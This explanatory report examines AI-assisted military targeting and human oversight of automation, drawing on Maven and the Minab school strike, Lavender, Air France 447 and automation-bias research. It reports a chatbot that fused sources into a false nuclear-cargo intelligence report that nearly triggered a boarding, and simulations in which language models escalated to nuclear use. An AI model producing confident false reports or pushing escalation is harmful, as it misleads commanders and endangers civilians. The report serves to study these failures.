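Claims from recent wars are harder to check. Israel said that it and its allies had stopped 99 percent of more than 300 drones and missiles that Iran launched in April 2024. That would mean about three got through, but a US official told ABC News that at least nine missiles had hit two air bases. The total also combined slow drones with ballistic missiles, which are much harder to stop. After the June 2025 war, Israel reported intercepting about 86 percent of Iran's ballistic missiles. The Telegraph later published satellite radar data, analyzed by researchers at Oregon State University, that indicated hits on five military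 sites. Israel had not disclosed those hits.

Governments have a legitimate reason to hide missile hits, since the attacker could use that information to improve its aim. Satellite images can reveal some of the damage, but they cannot show whether a missile that did not arrive was intercepted or failed.

An interception rate can also change quickly once the enemy adapts. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Ukraine's rate against ballistic missiles had dropped from 37 percent in August to 6 percent in September. Officials attributed the drop to Russian changes that made the missiles swerve or dive steeply at the end of their flight, which made their path harder for Patriot's software to predict.

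## Choosing targets and reading intelligence with AI

Armed forces now use AI for much of the work of choosing ground targets and studying the evidence about them. A missile-defense crew has to identify an object that is already approaching, but before most attacks on ground targets, someone must decide whether a particular building or person is worth attacking. The evidence may be an old satellite image, a phone number or a car's route through a city, and analysts often have hours or weeks to study it.

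### How a targeting decision is built

The procedure varies with the urgency of the strike, but a US targeting decision generally has six steps:

1. Collection: satellites, drones, radars and intercepted communications supply data.
2. Identification: analysts work out what an object is and who uses it. For a fixed site they enter the answer in a database, where it may stay for years.
3. Nomination: staff propose the target and explain what attacking it would achieve.
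4. Review: lawyers check that the attack would be lawful, and specialists estimate the harm to civilians. Staff also compare the location with a no-strike list of places such as hospitals and schools.
5. Approval: a commander decides whether to attack, when and with what weapon.
6. Assessment: analysts study what the weapon hit and whether another strike is necessary.

Planners may spend months on a target they choose in advance. When a target appears during combat, a crew and a commander may go through the same steps in minutes.

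The Pentagon's main AI system for this work began in 2017 as Project Maven, an experiment to help analysts find objects in drone footage. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, comes from the data company Palantir and now has a part in most steps of choosing targets and reading intelligence. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the system combines satellite, drone, radar and signals data, classifies targets and recommends weapons. A language model inside it, Anthropic's Claude, has ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has said humans kept the final decision on what to attack and when, which would make Maven a decision support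 system rather than an autonomous weapon.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier finding that an Army corps using Maven needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports 13,500 US strikes in Iran, almost all of them supported by Maven.

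Those figures measure output. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed in the war.

### Kunduz and Kabul

Official reviews of two American strikes in Afghanistan show how people make targeting errors without AI choosing the target.

On October 3, 2015, an AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders in Kunduz, killing 42 people. The crew meant to hit a government building nearby that the Taliban had reportedly seized. US Central Command's investigation, released in April 2016, found a series of failures:

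1. The crew took off early to support troops under fire, without a full briefing and without the no-strike list loaded.
2. A communications link failed in flight, so headquarters could not send updates.
3. The crew moved away from the city after an apparent missile threat, which made the aircraft's targeting system less precise. When they entered the correct coordinates, it pointed at an open field.
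4. They looked for a building nearby that matched the verbal description and settled on the hospital.
5. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters. The hospital was on the no-strike list there, but nobody made the connection.

Identification failed first, and then the review that should have caught the mistake failed too. Doctors Without Borders had given US forces the hospital's location days earlier. A simple program could have caught the mistake by measuring the distance on a map between the aim point and each protected site on a list. This is a very old kind of rule-based automation. It would have worked only if a copy of the list had been on board or if software at headquarters had checked incoming coordinates.

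The Kabul strike of August 29, 2021 would have been much harder to prevent with software. Three days earlier, a bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and U.S. forces had received intelligence warnings of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. A drone team followed such a car for about eight hours. They mistook its driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for a terrorist and thought the water containers he was loading were explosives. The missile killed him and nine others, seven of them children. The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias, errors in execution and poor communication, and found no violation of the law of war.

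Identification failed here too, but the error was about the man's intent. A recognition program would have labeled the car, the man and the containers correctly, but it could not have determined what he intended. It might have helped just before the launch, when the team missed a child who was visible near the car with two minutes left. Software that marks people in drone footage already existed. Said recommended assigning people in the strike cell to a "red team" that challenges what everyone else believes.

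Neither case yields a human error rate, because both became famous for going wrong. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, describes both as machine failures, listing Kunduz as a coordinate error by the targeting system and Kabul as a misidentification by AI-assisted analysis. The first description leaves out the crew's choice of building and the missed check at headquarters, and Said's public findings do not support the second.

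### How accurately Maven identifies objects

The little public evidence on accuracy does not favor the machine. Military Times, citing Defense Department data, puts Maven's rate of correct identification at roughly 60 percent. A 2024 Bloomberg report on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps gave a similar figure for tanks. Unusually, it also gave a rate for the corps's human analysts, who were right about 84 percent of the time. In snow, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent.

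These figures are at least two years old, and the software has changed since. A single percentage does not separate misses from false alarms. But the drop in performance in snow is typical of learned systems in unfamiliar conditions, and an enemy can create such conditions on purpose. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are all camouflaged.

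A strike can be wrong even when the target object was correctly identified. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the US raid in Syria in October 2019 that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, it reports that Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, Barakat, said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If this account is right, Maven was better than people at detecting the vehicle, but the detection led to an attack on men wrongly taken for a threat.

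Shabibi also examined Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found that civilian harm rose and no evidence that the software had reduced it. This is a fair objection to claims of a proven benefit, but it does not show that Maven caused the rise, because the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes there earlier that year and US forces were attacking more often. The number of strikes that Maven aided remains classified.

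### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The best-supported death toll is more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. It comes from a Bloomberg investigation summarized in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. In April, the prosecutor in Minab reported 156 dead, including 120 students and 26 teachers, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). UN and Iranian officials had earlier counted at least 168 dead.

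The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, though Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials planned to hold back a Pentagon inquiry until after the November midterm elections, though it had been nearly complete for months. The account of what went wrong therefore depends on anonymous officials, although more than two dozen spoke to Bloomberg.

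They agree on the main cause. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and the main US targeting database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. Walls had separated the school from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. In 2019 American analysts noticed changes at the site and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. That report is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, unless the officials' images were older than reported or someone misread them.

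The role of AI is disputed. Officials told Bloomberg that investigators considered over-reliance on AI a contributing cause, and that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. None of the reporting shows that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school.

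These positions are more compatible than they sound. People made the original error by failing to update a record. Maven seems to have passed the error on and helped planners turn the outdated record into one of the recommended targets for the first day. The staff then had little time to find the error, because the collapse of negotiations with Iran left them only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. A single team reviewing them all around the clock for three days would have had just over four minutes for each.

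Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target, and The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. They were checking one another's work against the same wrong entry, which makes this a common-cause failure. An independent review might have helped, but the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site, and the rules did not require it.

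A similar mistake happened in May 1999, long before Maven existed, when an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had wanted to destroy a Yugoslav arms agency but had located it wrongly on a map. Several databases still listed the embassy at its old address three years after it moved, so the check against protected sites found no conflict. The director of the CIA, George Tenet, told Congress that one intelligence officer had doubted the target, but the strike went ahead. Outdated records can mislead a staff with or without AI. Maven mainly changed how many records a staff could turn into strikes in a day.

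### Changes to Maven after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarizes another Bloomberg report. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more public information and has stricter rules for refreshing old targets before a strike.

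Software's errors do less harm when it looks for reasons not to attack than when it nominates targets. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 planned targets are civilian sites, and that the software flags 8 of those 10 along with 10 percent of the genuine targets. Analysts would have 107 flags to check, and 99 of them would be false alarms. Each false alarm would require only a second look at a building, and the checks would prevent eight wrongful strikes. The same error rates would be intolerable in software that nominates targets.

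Such a check might well have worked at Minab, because the school had its own website and was active on social media. But no one has published figures on how often the new version catches a wrong entry. It also cannot correct the authoritative databases, so the next planner may meet the same error unless an analyst fixes it. The two civilian sites it misses in the example may also be at greater risk if reviewers take the absence of a flag as clearance.

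### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, a mistaken intelligence report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. CNN revealed the incident on September 18, citing people familiar with it. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the sequence:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot.
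2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were ready to board, and aircraft were in the air.
5. Officials took a closer look at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the operation.

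The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. CNN could not establish what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. It is also unknown how the officials found the error, which is unfortunate because other headquarters could copy their method.

The third step may have done as much damage as the second. Readers normally take a standard report as a sign that a trained analyst has weighed the sources. This report used the standard format without that work, and readers had no way to tell. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, that there have always been bad intelligence officers who never ask where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source. Hindustan Times'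 *US military AI blunder* reports that, according to officials, the government has no single standard for checking what AI produces.

American intelligence made this kind of mistake about a Chinese ship in 1993, without using a chatbot. The United States accused the container ship Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US forces shadowed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. The mistake took weeks of diplomacy to clear up, but there was time for an inspection. In 2026, people caught the machine's error only shortly before the boarding.

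### Lavender's 10 percent error rate

The most widely quoted error rate for an AI targeting system is 10 percent, for Israel's Lavender. It comes from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, which drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members early in the war. About two weeks into the fighting, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that roughly 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the lists.

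The army denied this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition. Abraham's sources said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to make sure it was a man. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that targeting errors reflected the level of confidence commanders chose to accept.

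If the 10 percent figure is accurate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked did not belong on the list. The share of strikes that hit the wrong person could be different, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and also struck targets from other sources. The figure also does not measure how many members the system missed. Gaza had about 2.3 million people, so the same system would have correctly left unmarked more than 99.8 percent of those who were not members, but that rate does not show how likely a person on the list was to be there by mistake.

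If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 mistakes, chance alone means the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 14 percent. The checkers worked for the same army and presumably relied on much of the same intelligence, so their check was not independent. The officers said the false matches included police, rescue workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or had been given his old phone. Nobody has published a similar check of lists that analysts compiled by hand, so there is no human error rate to compare with this one.

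### Planning contests between people and software

Once commanders have targets, staff must decide which aircraft or weapons to send. In 2025, the US Air Force began a series of experiments that tested software against people on this kind of problem, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

The software was much faster than people. In one comparison that Major General Robert Claude described in September 2025, people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, and software took about 10 seconds to produce ten, but he said that not all of the software's plans were viable. In the second experiment, with six teams from industry and one from the Air Force, two of the companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

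The quality of the software's plans looked much better in later results. The Air Force reported that 97 percent of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made. People took about 19 minutes, and the software was up to 90 percent faster.

This is the strongest published evidence that software can beat military staff at a task close to targeting, and the gap is too large to dismiss. However, it does not meet several of the conditions for a valid comparison. The 97 percent figure is for the best program, while the 48 percent figure appears to cover the human crews in general. The Air Force released the figures in a press statement that gave few details about how the plans were scored, who rated them, or whether the raters knew which ones came from software. The crews may also have lacked the tools they would have on duty, since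 a real operations center rarely plans from scratch in 19 minutes and sends out the result unchecked.

The problems were also exercises that specified the target, so a program could score 100 percent at matching weapons to targets and still plan an attack on a school. A commander cannot use 6,000 plans, because reading them at a minute each would take 100 hours. In practice, another program would have to pick the few that anyone reads, and the quality of that selection would matter more than the average quality of the plans.

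### Language models in crisis simulations

Researchers have also put language models in the place of political and military leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study released in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play opposing nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from minor ones to surrender. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

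Different models give different advice. In a 2025 benchmark, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies asked seven models questions based on 400 scenarios written by experts. Some, including Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B, recommended escalation noticeably more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. A headquarters that replaced one model with another could therefore change the advice its commanders receive without intending to. All of these models are now out of date, so the particular rankings mean little.

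Neither study had people play the same games, so they cannot show that models are more warlike than leaders would be. In an older experiment where people and models did play the same game, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts work in teams on a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the teams. The overall pattern of choices was similar, but the models differed from the experts on many individual actions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices, which suggests that it was not really simulating the people described to it.

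Even a perfectly matched experiment of this kind would not produce an error rate. A targeting decision can be wrong because of a fact, such as the building being a school, but whether a leader was wrong to mobilize in a crisis depends on what the opponent would have done otherwise. In a simulation, the designers also choose how the opponent behaves. These studies are useful for finding tendencies, such as a change in behavior under a deadline, that users should know about before they ask a model for advice.

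### What can be said about relative error rates

Nobody outside the armed forces can calculate whether AI-assisted strikes go wrong more or less often than others, and probably nobody inside can either, because that requires a record of which strikes used AI. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an article in favor of binding rules, reports that journalists and others pressed the United States about AI-enabled strikes that had reportedly killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. The Pentagon answered that it could not determine whether its forces had used AI in them. In Iran, if Maven supported almost every strike, there are hardly any other strikes to compare them with.

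The best public estimate of the human error rate predates Project Maven. For *The Uncounted* (2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of 103 airstrikes by the US-led coalition in northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed civilians. The coalition's figures for the campaign implied about one in 157. Some of those civilians died near real targets, so not every case was a misidentification, and the area Khan and Gopal visited may not represent the whole war. Still, the human error rate could be dozens of times higher than the official one. A machine would therefore face a much harder test if it were compared with the official rate instead of the rate found on the ground.

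Given that uncertainty, critics cannot infer from Minab that AI made targeting less accurate, since the same sort of error occurred in Belgrade without AI. Nor can advocates infer from the failures at Kunduz and Kabul that software would do better. Analysts were more accurate than software at recognizing a tank, the one task with figures for both, while the best software was more accurate on the DASH planning problems.

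In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up with the pace of attack. Bloomberg's 2024 report quoted an officer who could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. At the faster pace, the error rate would have to fall by more than 60 percent to keep the number of wrong approvals per hour from rising.

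## How well people supervise automation

Most of the systems described so far rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. An anesthetist watches the drug pumps, and a commander approves the targets that software proposes. A commander who approves 80 an hour has 45 seconds for each. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people notice rare errors while watching a system that is usually right, and the results are mostly discouraging.

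### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem. Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied the control of industrial plants, used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one would expect. Designers automate a plant because they regard its operator as unreliable, but they leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate. The operator's remaining job is to watch the automation for faults and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for faults, and automation deprives them of the practice they need to take over.

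Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overcorrects and makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Yet operators tend to take over from automation when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

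Operators also need a current picture of what the process is doing. People who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture, but someone who must take over from automation within seconds has to decide without it. Good automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

Bainbridge's more basic objection to monitoring is that if a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more factors faster than a person, nobody can check each decision as it is made. The supervisor can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, using the same human judgment that the designer thought inadequate. This argument is weaker where an answer is easier to check than to find. For example, an analyst who could not search a whole country for missile launchers may still see at once that the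 object in a picture is a tractor.

She also warned that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned as manual operators, which later generations would not have. The most successful automation may therefore require the most training, because people seldom have to correct it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to her paper, objects to treating variation in what people do as a liability and argues that few of the usual safety measures would work without it. That argument fits what Holbrook's NASA team learned from pilots and controllers.

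### How attention declines

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long anti-submarine patrols missed echoes. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test around a blank clock face. A pointer moved one step every second, and 12 times in each half hour it jumped two steps. Volunteers watched it for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. Mackworth reported in 1948 that they missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half hour, 26 percent in the second and 28 percent in the last.

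Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, claims that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That slightly overstates the problem, since Mackworth's volunteers still caught 72 percent of the jumps they were watching for at the end of the test. But they knew a signal would come every few minutes, whereas a supervisor of good automation may wait months for a fault.

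People are also more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for a tool in cluttered images somewhat like X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 image in 100 did. If people review a machine's output in the same way, they will catch a smaller share of its errors as the machine improves.

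### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to act on a system's output, or on the absence of an alert, despite other available evidence. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the system without checking it or despite evidence against it.

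*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task. They tracked a target with a joystick and responded to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that was meant to announce each event and recommend a response, but it did not announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

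| | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| **All events** | **100** | **88.7** | **83.7** |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it did not flag, compared with 3 percent for students without it. They followed its wrong instructions 65 percent of the time, although accurate gauges were on the same screen. They did this even though they thought the aid made mistakes. On average they guessed that it was right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent.

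Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) stress in *Does automation bias decision-making?* that people without the aid outperformed those who had it. This is true of the events on which the aid failed, but the aided group did better over the whole session. The aid would have done more harm than good only if it had failed on more than about 20 percent of events, assuming the students behaved the same way. However, the students' supervision added very little. Someone who obeyed every instruction and ignored the gauges would have scored 88, less than a point below the aided students.

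Complacency is a related failure in which people check an automated system too rarely. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, volunteers flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. They detected 33 percent of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82 percent when it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. Volunteers with no other tasks detected nearly all the failures.

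Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that complacency depends largely on where people direct their attention when several tasks compete for it. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not remove it. Looking less often at something that rarely fails is partly sensible because it frees attention for other displays, but it becomes dangerous when a failure would have severe consequences.

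Drivers show the same behavior. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 email in which Tesla's president said he had become so comfortable while testing the company's Autopilot that he drove past exits, absorbed in emails and calls. Weeks later, a driver using Autopilot, who had ignored several alerts, died when his car hit a white trailer. US regulators later examined nearly a thousand Tesla crashes and found that foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal ones.

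### Higher levels of automation and lost skills

Automation may highlight information, recommend an action, or carry out the action. Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared such levels of automation. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people performed worse when it failed and knew less about what was going on. The losses were greatest when automation moved from analyzing information to choosing the action. This finding implies that a program that recommends a strike carries more risk of these losses than one that points out an unusual vehicle.

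Loss of skill is less uniform than Bainbridge expected. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator while varying how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were still fairly good, even among those who said they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognizing a failed instrument. A pilot who can fly a steady course by hand may therefore still be unready to take over in an emergency, when the first task is to work out what has failed.

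### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The final report of the French accident investigators, published in 2012, gives this sequence:

1. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent.
2. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The captain had left for his rest break a few minutes earlier, so two copilots were at the controls.
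3. The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet and lost speed.
4. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began to sound and continued for 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it.
5. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling. When the captain returned, it was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute.
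6. At very low measured speeds, the computers rejected the data they needed for the stall warning, and it stopped. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right action, the warning started again.
7. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected.

The crew could have kept the aircraft safe by holding its usual nose angle and thrust until the ice cleared. They had only a few seconds to work this out, and the copilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. After the handover, the automated bars that show pilots where to point the nose disappeared and reappeared several times, and the investigators thought the bars might have made the pilot's climb seem correct.

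This accident involved almost everything Bainbridge described, including a sudden handover to pilots who lacked practice and did not understand what the aircraft was doing. But it does not show how often such handovers fail. The investigators studied 13 earlier cases in which Airbus crews lost reliable airspeed while cruising, and all of those crews landed safely. Removing the pilots would not have solved the problem by itself, because the autopilot disconnected when it no longer had trustworthy data.

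### Experiments on military decisions

Military supervisors often have even less time. In a 2004 paper on time-critical decision aids, Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, argued that people tend to stop looking for contradictory information once a computer has offered a solution. Time pressure, she argued, makes this worse. She favored high levels of automation for rigid tasks with a low chance of failure, but not for military command, where conditions keep changing. The Patriot crews of 2003 fit the pattern she described, as they were trained to react quickly and trust the system.

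*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. In each of ten rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI program then gave a recommendation, which the researchers randomly made right or wrong. Participants could then change their answer.

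Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. If half of the advice was wrong, as the design implies, it contradicted them about half the time, so they changed their answer in slightly under half of the disagreements. They were most likely to follow a human analyst who had "undergone extensive testing and training", but when the adviser was still in training, they gave more weight to the AI than to the person.

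People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The 16 percent figure is uncertain because few participants had that much knowledge and experience. Only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI fully correctly.

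Changing an answer isn't necessarily an error. On average, participants got 2.65 of 5 practice rounds right, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by taking advice. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. Trained soldiers might therefore defer less than the public did, but the experiment did not test any.

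In a 2024 study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, the cognitive scientist Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants images of enemies and civilians, then asked them to identify one and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, so its advice carried no information. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. The study does measure damage to accuracy, although these participants were not soldiers either and no lives were at stake.

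The stakes are highest in nuclear command. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warn in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that leaders in a crisis could defer to an early-warning system instead of using their own judgment. They add that automation, used well, could give those leaders more time to decide.

### When a person and AI together beat either alone

Researchers can test whether a person does better with AI than without it, or they can use a harder test of whether the two together do better than either alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains that the easier test proves little when the AI is more accurate than the person, because the person can pass it by agreeing with the AI every time. There would then be no reason to involve the person unless law or ethics required it. The MASAI breast-screening trial used the easier test, since none of its groups had AI reading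 alone.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) applied both tests to 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
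| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI help, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The last two rows matter most for the argument about replacing operators. People who were better than the AI gained from its advice, but when the person was the weaker of the two, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

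In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone at one task and better than either alone at another. The AI was right 73 percent of the time in both tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, and people with the AI 69 percent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, and people with the AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That would explain why skilled supervisors gain the most, but the experiments did not test it.

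Pairing people with AI reduced performance in decisions between fixed options (g of −0.27), such as whether to approve a target. It seemed to improve the creation of content such as text or images, though that gain was not statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

The standard of "the better of the two" is also demanding, because a commander must know beforehand which is better. In war, the answer may change with the weather or the enemy's methods. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, cites an experiment on three difficult tasks in which people working with AI failed to beat the AI alone even on cases unlike its training data, where people might be expected to help most. It also notes that the average loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023.

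Newer evidence suggests that the loss persists. In *AutoAnalysis*, a preprint dated October 26, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone.

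That analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Unlike the 2024 analysis, it found that people gained more when the AI provided explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these patterns are exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

Some pairs of a person and a machine perform better than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people and a language model each decided how much stock to order with the help of a standard ordering algorithm. People who also saw the language model's proposal scored about 10 percent higher than the better of the two working without the other. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites an analysis of 52 studies in which such gains were less common than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside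 their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

### The arithmetic of review

A simple formula shows when a reviewer reduces errors. Let e be the share of cases in which the machine errs, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrules:

total error = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

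Suppose the machine errs in 5 percent of cases and the reviewer wrongly overrules 3 percent of its correct outputs. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors brings the total down to

0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0385, or about 3.9 percent

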